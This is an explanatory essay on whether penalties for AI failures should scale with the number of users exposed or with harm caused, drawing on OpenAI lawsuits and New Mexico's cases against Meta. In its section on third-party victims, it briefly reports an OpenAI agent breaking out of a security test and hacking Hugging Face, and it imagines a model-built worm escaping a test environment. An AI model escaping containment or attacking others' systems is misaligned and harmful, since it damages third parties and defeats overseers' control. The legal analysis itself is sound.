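# Should liability for AI failures grow with the number of users exposed?

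## What a penalty can be multiplied by

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a wrong or for the harm it caused. Carmakers and drug companies have long faced it, but companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face it at an unusual scale because they run the same model for everybody. A faulty batch of brakes endangers the people in and around the cars that have them, while a fault in the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can reach every user soon after an update. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users.

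Lawmakers and courts can set what the developer then owes as a fixed sum for each person within reach of the fault or as a charge for the damage the fault did, and they can cap either amount. The developer is the company that trains and releases a model, and a deployer is a company that uses the model in a product or service. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. The choice of penalty matters for safety because failures differ in how often they happen and how much harm they do. A chatbot that gets small tax questions wrong produces a common trivial failure, which happens often and does each person little harm. A model that helps someone shut down a power grid produces a rare severe failure, which is unlikely in any given year but does very large harm. A rule that makes companies careful about tax answers may do little to make them prevent attacks on power grids.

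### Five ways to count one fault

Suppose an update makes a chatbot too agreeable, so that now and then it goes along with a suicidal user instead of steering that person towards help. This is close to what real plaintiffs allege. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list among the alleged harms a failure to discourage suicide, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions. After such an update one could count:

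- the users exposed, meaning everyone within reach of the fault, whether or not any injury follows
- the users affected, meaning those who received a bad reply
- the violations, meaning separate breaches of a legal rule
- the people injured
- the money lost, such as medical bills and missed wages

Harm covers only actual injuries and losses. Violations are the hardest of the five to count. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. One false sentence on a web page might be one violation, one per customer who read it, or one per sale, depending on the statute's wording and the judge.

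OpenAI's figures illustrate how far apart these counts can be. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users, and what share of messages, show signs of serious distress in a given week. The news site The Decoder multiplied the user shares by ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The table below repeats that calculation and applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion users of September 2026. The shares may have changed since, but OpenAI's later posts on the subject, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), give no new ones. The last column uses the message volume of mid-2025, which United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts at over 2.5 billion a day, or about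 17.5 billion a week.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% | 1.75 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% | 8.75 million |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% | 5.25 million |

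So the users exposed to the imagined fault outnumber those for whom it would be most dangerous by more than 600 to one. Counting messages instead of people raises the total again. Based on the 700 million weekly users of mid-2025, the suicide row has about eight messages for each person it counts, though the message share is a little broader because it includes implicit signs.

The 1.8 million figure counts people whom a bad reply could hurt badly, not people who have been harmed. People in distress use chatbots as they use everything else, and how many of them get a bad reply is much less clear. OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and scored it as behaving properly 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. It warned that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. If one in a hundred of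 the 1.8 million received an unsafe reply (an invented rate, for illustration), 18,000 users would be affected. Even that count would depend on who judged the replies, because the clinicians OpenAI asked to rate them agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

A penalty could also be multiplied by the number of people who sue. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy and litigation group, filed four new suits for individuals on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix count a dozen earlier ones from the same group. That makes sixteen complaints against 1.2 billion weekly users, or one for every 75 million. The comparison is crude because other lawyers have filed suits too, many injured people never sue, and a complaint is only an allegation. But the penalty depends far more on what is counted than on the amount set for each. At $100 for each one counted, the fault would cost OpenAI $120 billion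 if the law counted users exposed, $180 million if it counted users showing suicidal intent, and $1.8 million if it counted the 18,000 unsafe replies.

The large figures are also imprecise. OpenAI says that its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that the rows of the table shouldn't be added together because the categories overlap. According to a footnote in a study that OpenAI researchers co-wrote, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the company counted logins and, for visitors without an account, browser cookies, so one person with two accounts can appear twice. If a penalty is a fixed sum for each user, a 10% error in the user count produces a 10% error in the penalty. A court that awards money to named victims for proven injuries avoids this problem, but finding and proving the injuries is harder.

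### Three formulas

A reach-scaled penalty multiplies a fixed sum by a count of people or of violations. In its simplest form:

payment = fixed sum × people exposed

The sum stays the same whether a person lost a night's sleep, lost their life savings or noticed nothing. Lawmakers can instead multiply by the number of people affected or the number of violations, and as the $100 example suggests, this can change the penalty by several orders of magnitude.

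A harm-scaled penalty follows the size of the injury or loss. After an accident the payment is just the total of the losses. Before it, a company can only estimate an average:

expected payment = people × chance of harm to each × size of the harm

If 1.2 billion people each face a one-in-ten-million chance of an injury worth $5 million, the company should expect 120 injuries and $600 million in payments. The same average could come from unrelated injuries spread evenly over the years, or from rare faults that each injure many people at once, which insurers call correlated losses. Correlated losses are more likely with a model that runs identically for everyone than with, say, separate doctors who make separate mistakes.

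A capped penalty takes whatever amount the developer would otherwise owe and cuts it off at a limit:

payment = the lesser of the amount owed and the ceiling

The ceiling may be a fixed sum or a share of turnover (the company's annual revenue), and lawmakers can add one to either of the other formulas. Liability can also be limited where no legislature has set a ceiling. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company cannot pay more than its resources allow, and that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair.

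### Who pays, and who collects

Most injury claims in the United States fall under tort law, which lets people sue those who wronged them. Judges made most of its rules, which vary by state. Under negligence, the ordinary standard, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts treat a breach of a safety statute, or of an industry's own safety standards, as strong evidence of carelessness.

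Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add others. Product liability, the law on defective goods, mixes strict and negligence-like standards. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* also considers public nuisance, a claim about interference with rights shared by the whole public.

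Those standards settle whether a developer owes anything. How much it owes, and to whom, depends on the kind of payment.

Compensatory damages, the plainest harm-scaled penalty, go to victims to cover their proven losses. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter especially bad conduct. They go mostly to the victim, although some states take a share. Statutory damages are a sum per violation, set by law, that the person wronged collects without proving any loss. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, sets $1,000 for a negligent violation. Multiplying such a sum by millions of people produces a reach-scaled penalty. Civil penalties go to a public authority that sues over a broken law. In the October suits, the eight states want civil penalties and damages. They also want court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI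 over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court order isn't multiplied by the number of people affected, but complying with it can cost a company a lot.

A class action is a procedure in which one or more people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. If a judge approves the class, the result binds every member who has not opted out. It matters most when each loss is small, because hardly anyone hires a lawyer over $50. The day before the states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. For many of the suits over deaths and self-harm, a California court has instead coordinated the cases into a single proceeding, which lets it manage them together while each family keeps its own claim. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes one of the claimants, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old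 son died. His claim depends on what happened to his son, and the size of ChatGPT's user base does not directly affect the loss.

### When a penalty prevents a failure

The economic argument for liability is that a company prevents a failure when prevention costs less than the liability it removes. Since nobody knows in advance whether the failure will happen, the company should compare the cost of prevention with the reduction in its expected liability, which is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount.

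Suppose a company could run a testing programme for $10 million a year that would halve the yearly chance of a failure, from 1% to 0.5%. If the company would owe $5 billion for that failure, the tests cut its expected liability from $50 million to $25 million, which is more than they cost. But if victims can trace the harm to the company only one time in five, the saving drops to $5 million, and a company that thinks only about money skips the tests, even though the danger to the public is the same. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe how this could happen with AI when a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank login and the victim never learns that AI was involved.

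A company's financial incentive to take a precaution depends on how much the precaution reduces its penalty, and that reduction can be small even when the total penalty is large. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 safeguards and model update cut the rate of improper replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Fewer bad replies should mean fewer injuries, and so a smaller penalty if the penalty scales with harm. But if the law charged for every user exposed to a model that still sometimes fails, the improvement would have saved the company nothing, because the same users would still be exposed. The company could lower that penalty only by removing the fault altogether or by having fewer users.

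All of this assumes the company estimates its own risks reasonably well. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the most eager developers will be those that most underestimate the danger of their models. In that case, even a perfectly designed penalty would rely on a wrong estimate of the risk. They also note that negligence rules can tempt a company not to investigate or record risks, for fear that plaintiffs will later use the records in court.

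### Victims who never opened the model

An AI failure can also harm people who don't use the system. Under American law, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who, while testing an unreleased model, ask it to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of computers around the world, even though the model has no users outside the company. In another of their cases, a single malicious user builds the worm with a released model that lacks proper safeguards.

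Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) broke out of a security test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was not using the agent.

Exposure therefore has to include everyone a fault could reach, not only customers. This wider definition is more accurate but much harder to apply. OpenAI can roughly count its logins, but nobody keeps a list of the people whose computers a worm might have reached. A legislature that wants a number it can look up will be tempted to use the user count, even though that count is zero or one in some of the worst cases.

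A model with a billion users might have a fault that injures none of them, while the only user of another model might use it to cause $10 billion of damage to strangers. A charge per user would fall almost entirely on the first model's developer, and a charge for harm would fall entirely on the second's. A cap could reduce either charge to an amount the company would hardly notice. Which of these rules gives a developer the most reason to spend money now on preventing an unlikely disaster?

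## The case for charging per person exposed

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, took Meta to trial twice in 2026. Both times the state multiplied a penalty by a number of people and asked for billions of dollars. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the first case, recommends rewriting consumer protection law to match the scale of harm that digital companies can do.

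Most reasons for charging per person exposed concern harms that other kinds of liability miss. Suppose a developer lies about what it does with people's conversations, and each of 100 million users loses something worth $2, for a total of $200 million. Nobody will sue alone over $2, and even in a class action someone has to show what each member lost. The developer might therefore owe nothing under a penalty based on proven losses, but it would still owe money under one that charges a fixed sum per person.

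Proof is even harder when the harm is psychological. Bryan Biedscheid, the judge in New Mexico's first case, found that Meta's platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. But the evidence he reviews in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also points to genes, family and community violence, and rival platforms that teenagers use more. A depressed teenager who sued alone would have to separate Instagram's effect from all of these. Privacy harms are also hard to prove, because people may never learn what a stranger who bought their data did with it.

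Counting people can also be quick. The jury in that case reached its verdict a day after the trial closed, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*. Biedscheid, who had to work out what repairing the harm would cost, ruled eleven weeks after the second phase ended. This comparison slightly overstates how much faster counting is, since the jury had already heard seven weeks of evidence and Biedscheid had much besides money to decide.

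Charging per person exposed also makes liability depend less on luck. Two developers might skip the same tests and each release the same faulty chatbot to a million people, but only one has a user who follows its dangerous advice and dies. Under a harm-scaled rule, the other developer owes nothing, although it was just as careless. If putting people in danger without good reason wrongs them even when they escape harm, both developers should pay. Courts similarly punish drunk drivers who get home without hitting anybody.

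Charging per person exposed works better for serious risks than for slight ones. Even sober drivers endanger other people a little, and they owe nothing for that risk. So the charge should depend at least partly on how dangerous the exposure was. Legislators could in principle set it at each person's chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

The charge per user should equal the expected harm to each user, which is 50 cents for a one-in-ten-million chance of a $5 million injury. The developer would then pay the same total it should expect to pay under a harm-scaled rule if every victim could prove a claim, but nobody would have to trace an injury to the model. A charge of $5,000 per person is right if each person runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of that injury. A legislature that picks a round number is unlikely to choose a charge close to the expected harm.

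Supporters also point out that revenue grows with reach. A flat fine of $10 million takes half the yearly revenue of a company with a million users who each pay $20 a year, but only 0.5% if the company has 100 million such users. A charge of $10 per user takes half from both. The argument works well for subscription and advertising businesses. It is weaker for a developer that gives its model away for anyone to download, since that developer may reach millions of people and earn nothing from them.

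### More harm, or a different harm

Charging per person exposed treats a wrong to a million people as a million separate wrongs, so the penalty grows in proportion to reach. In an early, unfinished draft, *Taking Scale Seriously in Robotics and A.I. Law* (2023), the law professors McKenna and Hartzog use the name "scale is more" for the view that a thousand identical acts do a thousand times as much harm as one. They think this is often true and often important, because the total harm can decide whether a precaution is worth its cost.

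McKenna and Hartzog contrast this with cases where "scale is different", in which growth can change a problem in four ways. It can change who is affected, because a company can use data collected from some people to draw conclusions about similar people whose data it never had. It can also create problems that didn't exist in small numbers. One employer's biased hiring software denies an applicant one job, but if every employer's software has the same bias, the applicant may lose a whole career. Growth can expose a wrong that looked trivial, such as an interface trick that barely harms each user. And it can make a remedy stop working. McKenna and Hartzog doubt that private suits compensating individuals will deal with harms that appear only beyond a certain size.

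That doubt favours letting a public authority charge for everybody at once. But a charge per person can be too low. In the hiring example, the number of applicants is the same whether one employer or all of them use the biased software, so the total charge wouldn't rise as more employers adopted it, even though each applicant would lose far more. The charge can also be too high. McKenna and Hartzog note that once a practice becomes normal, people and technology sometimes adapt to it, and the harm to each person falls. A developer's bill would then keep growing with its user base even as its product became less dangerous to each user.

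### What New Mexico charged Meta for

The first trial began in Santa Fe in February 2026. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, including about the risk from sexual predators. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection statute, allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. The state's lawyers asked the jury to count 207,800 monthly teenage users, once for misleading statements and once for "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience:

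207,800 users × 2 × $5,000 = about $2.08 billion

The state said the user count came from Meta itself, the news site Quartz reported, but the number is less reliable than that suggests. An expert witness testified that Instagram's monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico ranged from about 135,000 to just over 250,000 between 2018 and 2024, so the count depended heavily on the month chosen. KANW describes 37,500 teenagers as a quarter of those in the state, which implies a total of about 150,000. The state may have asked to charge Meta for more teenagers than New Mexico has, perhaps because the count included duplicate accounts or visitors.

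The jury arrived at a smaller number. It was told to decide how many people under 18 had used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. Each violation therefore meant one young person who used the platform uninformed. This test is narrower than exposure but doesn't require an injury. On 24 March the jurors settled on 37,500 people for each of the two counts, or 75,000 violations. At the maximum of $5,000 each, Meta owed $375 million.

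The jurors had no list of such teenagers to consult. Newsday (2026) reported that one juror, Linda Payton, said they had compromised on the number affected and then chosen the maximum penalty. She thought each child was worth the maximum. The compromise reduced both the state's count and the total penalty by 82%.

The New Mexico penalty hardly bothered Meta's investors. The company's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading, according to Newsday, which put its value at about $1.5 trillion. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) gives Meta's 2025 profit as about $60 billion, so the penalty was a little over two days' profit. The shares closed 8% down after a Los Angeles jury also found against the company in a personal injury case. Morningstar's *Meta* called the penalties in both cases "quite negligible" and pointed to the growing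 regulatory risk for social media. An 8% fall in a $1.5 trillion company is $120 billion, or 320 times the New Mexico penalty. If the verdicts caused the fall, shareholders probably feared many more cases.

Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury in May. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and asked for $953 million to repair the damage (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). On 6 August Biedscheid agreed that they were a nuisance and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He started from an economist's estimate of the cost of a programme of screening, treatment and education. He then cut the state's proposed 15 years to five and further reduced most of the amounts to reflect Meta's market share. He also ordered Meta to change its platforms, for example by stopping under-18s in New Mexico from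 having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots.

The fund covers harms that a count of users would miss. A child psychiatrist testified that children in crisis were sleeping in emergency room hallways because no psychiatric bed was free, and another expert described the burden on siblings, parents and schoolmates. Once a hospital's beds are full, each extra patient also makes things worse for the others. This is close to what McKenna and Hartzog mean by scale being different, and the court dealt with it by basing the fund on the cost of repairs. The fund came to one and a half times the per-person penalty. Investors were again calm, and *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) reports that the share price fell by half a percent.

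Meta said it would appeal the August ruling, and had said the same about the March verdict. KANW (2026) reported that Torrez expected the process to take "months, if not years". The court's order lets the five-year clock on the platform changes stop during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### Forty-four million violations

New Mexico's second case went much further towards charging for exposure alone. It grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. The case covered 26 misleading statements Facebook made between 2010 and 2021 about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The state argued that these statements had deceived its entire population, including people who didn't use Facebook. The jury accepted this in September and found 2.1 million violations on certain counts, according to ABC News' *Meta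 ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) explains that the total of almost 43.9 million violations reflects the statements and their expected audiences, so it counts the same people many times.

At $5,000 each, the violations came to $219.5 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew decided that they deserved the maximum but reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The reduced total is about five months of Meta's profit. The state's lawyers had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price. Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, although the company was also due to report its earnings that afternoon.

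Forty-eight other states or territories settled with Meta. ABC News puts that settlement at $18 billion, while Hendricks puts it at $459 million. Even if the higher figure is correct, they received an average of $375 million each, and New Mexico's judgment is 67 times that.

New Mexico may never collect the full penalty. Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction (*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, 2026). Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, partly because a larger sum would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years, while the debt grows by 15% a year. Whatever the state collects will go to school construction and other public building projects, not directly to the people whose data Facebook failed to protect.

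### Chatbot laws with a price per violation

California has applied a similar idea to AI. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Companies that run them must have a protocol to prevent the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

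The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot skips 200 reminders to the same 15-year-old, the family could claim $200,000 if each skipped reminder counts separately, or $1,000 if they all count as one. Violations are even harder to count when a suicide protocol is missing, since that could be one breach by the company, one per user, or one per conversation.

Whichever reading the courts adopt, SB 243 requires a real injury, so it isn't a pure charge for exposure. A user who talked to an unsafe chatbot and came to no harm gets nothing. The $1,000 only spares injured people from proving what their injury was worth.

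New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. A year of violations would cost a company at most about $5.5 million, which is $548 per user for a company with 10,000 users and about five cents per user for one with 100 million. Because the maximum is the same however many users a company has, the law lacks the link between penalty and reach that supporters of charging per person want.

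### Who decides what to count

An objection to charging per person exposed is that someone chooses the count after the events, and that choice determines the penalty. Both New Mexico cases used the same statute and the same $5,000 maximum. The table compares the counts from the two trials with two others that the second jury might have used.

| Case | What counts as one violation | Count | Total at $5,000 each |
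|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | A monthly teenage user, counted twice (the state's request) | 415,600 | $2.08 billion |
| Child safety | A young person using the platform uninformed, counted twice (the verdict) | 75,000 | $375 million |
| Facebook privacy | A misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Facebook privacy | A New Mexican whose data passed through an app tied to misuse | 1.1 million | $5.5 billion |
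| Facebook privacy | A member of a statement's expected audience (the verdict) | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

The two juries counted the same offence differently. In March, jurors counted unconscionable practices per teenager and found 37,500 violations. In September, The Dispute Index reports, the other jury found five. Meta's lawyer Matthew Nicholson complained that the September jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company warned that a penalty the size the state wanted would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves". Meta has an interest in saying so, but the uncertainty is real, and a developer can't weigh the cost of prevention against a penalty that might be $130,000 or $219.5 billion.

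Supporters can answer that legislatures are free to define the unit in advance. New York chose days, and Illinois amended its biometric privacy law in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person count once. A developer that knows the unit and the amount charged for each one can estimate what a violation would cost before it releases a model. This seems to me a good answer to the complaint about surprise.

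Even if a legislature defined a violation as one affected user, that unit might not be sensible, because it would still charge nothing for the strangers whose computers an escaped worm destroys. Judges can also depart from the formula, as Mathew did. The figure of $570 for deceiving a New Mexican comes from dividing $25 billion by the number of violations, and nobody chose it as the right penalty for deceiving one person.

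Torrez wants New Mexico's legislators to rewrite the Unfair Practices Act in their coming session. According to Hendricks, he complains that the $5,000 maximum hasn't kept up with inflation for more than 50 years. If legislators raise the maximum without defining a violation, people will still argue over how to count violations, with more money at stake.

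## The case for charging in proportion to harm

New Mexico's lawyers multiplied the penalties they sought by a number of people so that the total would match Meta's size. Defenders of harm-scaled liability reply that ordinary compensation already grows with a company's reach, because a faulty model with more users injures more people and its developer owes more. They add that no jury has to decide afterwards what counts as a violation.

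The same reasoning implies that the developer of a popular model should spend more on safety. Each year, fixing a fault saves the developer:

saving = users × fall in each user's chance of injury × cost of an injury

Suppose a fix costs $10 million a year and removes a one-in-a-million yearly chance that a user will suffer a $1 million injury.

| Users | Injuries prevented a year | Liability saved a year | Worth buying for $10 million? |
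|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | $1 million | No |
| 10 million | 10 | $10 million | Breaks even |
| 100 million | 100 | $100 million | Yes |
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | $1.2 billion | Yes |

A start-up with a million users would lose $9 million a year by buying the fix, but a developer with 1.2 billion users, as many as ChatGPT has, should be willing to pay up to $1.2 billion a year for it.

Charging in proportion to harm gives larger developers more reason to make fixes that cost about the same however many people use the model. When a developer retrains a model to respond better to suicidal users, for example, it pays once and every user gets the improved version. A carmaker has to put a stronger brake in every car, so its costs rise along with the injuries it prevents, and its size makes little difference to whether the brake is worth adding. Some AI precautions also cost more as the number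 of users grows. If having a second model check every conversation costs $2 per user a year and prevents only $1 of expected harm per user, it isn't worth the cost for a developer of any size.

The calculation also assumes that new users face the same risk as old ones. If a chatbot's first users are lonely teenagers and its later ones are accountants, a hundredfold rise in users may bring far less than a hundredfold rise in injuries. Compensation for actual injuries would reflect that difference, unlike a fixed charge per user.

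Compensation can also cover people who never used the model. Suppose that each year one user in 100 million would use a model to build a computer worm that does $10 billion of damage. A developer with 100 million users should then expect about one such worm a year and would owe compensation to all its victims, though few companies could pay that much.

American courts' usual test of carelessness makes the same comparison between the cost of a precaution and the harm it prevents. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand wrote it as a formula, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution when

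B < P × L

Here B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. With the figures above, skipping the fix is reasonable for a developer with 1 million users and negligent for one with 100 million. This holds even if only one injured user sues, because the developer should have considered everyone it could foresee putting at risk. Juries seldom see such precise figures, and judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done. But jurors can understand that a fault that could affect 100 million people deserved more testing.

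### When few victims collect

The example so far assumes that every injured person collects damages. If only one in twenty traces the injury to the model and wins compensation, a developer with 100 million users would pay for five of the 100 injuries each year. The fix would then save the developer $5 million a year, half of what the fix costs.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that this is the main situation in which punitive damages help. Courts should ordinarily award them, they say, only when whoever caused the harm had a significant chance of escaping liability. If q is the fraction of harms that lead to payment, the rule is:

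award = harm × 1/q

If one in twenty victims wins a claim, each winner would receive $20 million, with $1 million in compensation and $19 million in punitive damages. Five such awards total $100 million, which equals the harm to all 100 victims, so the fix is again worth its cost.

This formula doesn't depend on how badly the company behaved or how rich it is. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this is in tension with existing law, under which courts consider both. New Mexico's lawyers wanted a sum large enough to move Meta's share price, but under the 1/q rule a company's expected payment only has to equal the harm it does. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish the right people inside a corporation, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees responsible.

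Hylton and Miceli (2002) object in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* that q depends on the award. If one victim in ten sues and a court multiplies damages by ten, the other nine may sue too, and the company would then pay ten times the harm. In the example above, if all 100 victims sued and won $20 million each, the developer would pay $2 billion for $100 million of harm. Using data from two RAND studies of civil litigation, Hylton and Miceli arrived at what they called a preliminary estimate that the best multiplier for deterring injuries in general was about two.

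Hylton and Miceli's model assumes that victims know who hurt them but don't sue because suing is expensive. Many victims of AI misuse may not know that AI was involved. A robbed bank customer, for example, wouldn't find out that the thief used a chatbot just because the potential award was larger. The share of victims who sue might therefore stay low even if awards rise, and the overpayment might be smaller than Hylton and Miceli fear.

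They also show that lawsuits can cost more than they save. In one example, a $20 precaution cuts the chance of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, and a suit costs each side $61. If the victim can sue, the company takes the precaution, and the expected total cost of injuries, care and legal fees is $75.50. If nobody can sue, the company takes no precaution, and the expected total is $75. This is a reason to discourage such suits if the only goal is to save money, but not if the goal is to right wrongs. The objection applies best to small injuries, because legal fees are less likely to outweigh the benefit of preventing a $1 million loss.

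Juries would also have trouble estimating q, because they hear only from victims who sue. Their mistakes matter most when few victims collect. Guessing 2% when q is 5% raises the award in the example from $20 million to $50 million, while guessing 47% when q is 50% raises it only from $2 million to about $2.13 million. Jurors may not even try to estimate q. In experiments that Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman published in 2000, people asked to set punitive damages didn't award more when the wrongdoer had been less likely to get caught.

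The US Constitution also limits the multiplier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages for a couple whose compensatory damages were $1 million. It added that few awards would be constitutional if punitive damages were more than nine times compensatory damages. Total damages can therefore reach about ten times the harm, which fully makes up for missing claims only if at least one victim in ten collects. In the example, five awards of $10 million would still cost the developer $50 million, which is enough to justify buying a $10 million fix but not a $60 million one.

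Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, thinks the Court mainly wanted to stop one state from charging a company for harm done in others. On that reading, a jury in one state could count only a small part of the harm done by a chatbot with users in every state. She proposes dividing a large award into compensation for the plaintiff and "societal" compensation for others the defendant directly harmed. In the example, $19 million of each $20 million award would be for absent victims. This would keep one plaintiff from collecting money meant for twenty people, but someone would have to find the other nineteen or decide how to spend their share.

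### Harm that reasonable care leaves behind

Developers can owe compensation under negligence or strict liability, and the number of users affects the two differently. Take the developer with 100 million users again, and suppose a second fault causes another $100 million of injuries a year but would cost $300 million a year to remove. Under negligence, leaving the fault alone is reasonable, so the developer owes nothing and 100 injured people bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the developer owes them $100 million. It still won't remove the fault, because paying compensation is cheaper, but its liability grows with every user it adds.

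The liability rule can change whether a company offers a service at all. Under strict liability, the second fault costs the developer $1 per user a year. If the developer earns only 60 cents per user, it has to raise its price, limit who can use the model or withdraw it. Under negligence, it can keep growing while other people pay for the injuries.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 study with van der Merwe, argues that negligence is flexible enough for models that do many kinds of work, and that it takes better account than strict liability of benefits the developer can't charge for. If researchers use a model to find a new drug, patients may gain far more than the developer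 earns from the researchers' subscriptions. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the model's harms without crediting it for those gains. The argument seems weaker for a companion chatbot, since most of its benefits go to users, who could pay for them.

Critics of negligence usually complain that victims have to prove what a careful developer would have done differently, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan would ease this burden by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The OpenAI agent that hacked into Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate for this rule. Ramakrishnan would also let more people sue over economic or emotional injuries when a model behaves this way.

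Even so, a developer that persuaded the jury it had been careful would owe nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators in September 2026 to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also favours strict liability and would add punitive damages for near misses, incidents that did little harm but could easily have been catastrophes.

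Ramakrishnan doesn't think courts can manage the risks alone under any of these rules. He calls liability without regulation "in certain respects perverse" because fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating dangers that the public relies on them to find. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

### Two suits over teenagers' deaths

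*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of how these rules apply to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 the court let her product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge was willing to treat the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or how much the company owed.

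In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court. *Raine v. OpenAI* was the first of many suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT, including those now coordinated in California. The number of other people using ChatGPT doesn't change what the family lost, but it is relevant to how much care OpenAI should have taken.

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation on the claims against Character.AI, calls for a law that would hold chatbot companies to a duty of care. Families could then spend less time arguing about whether the company owed them that duty.

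### Lawsuits in place of new rules

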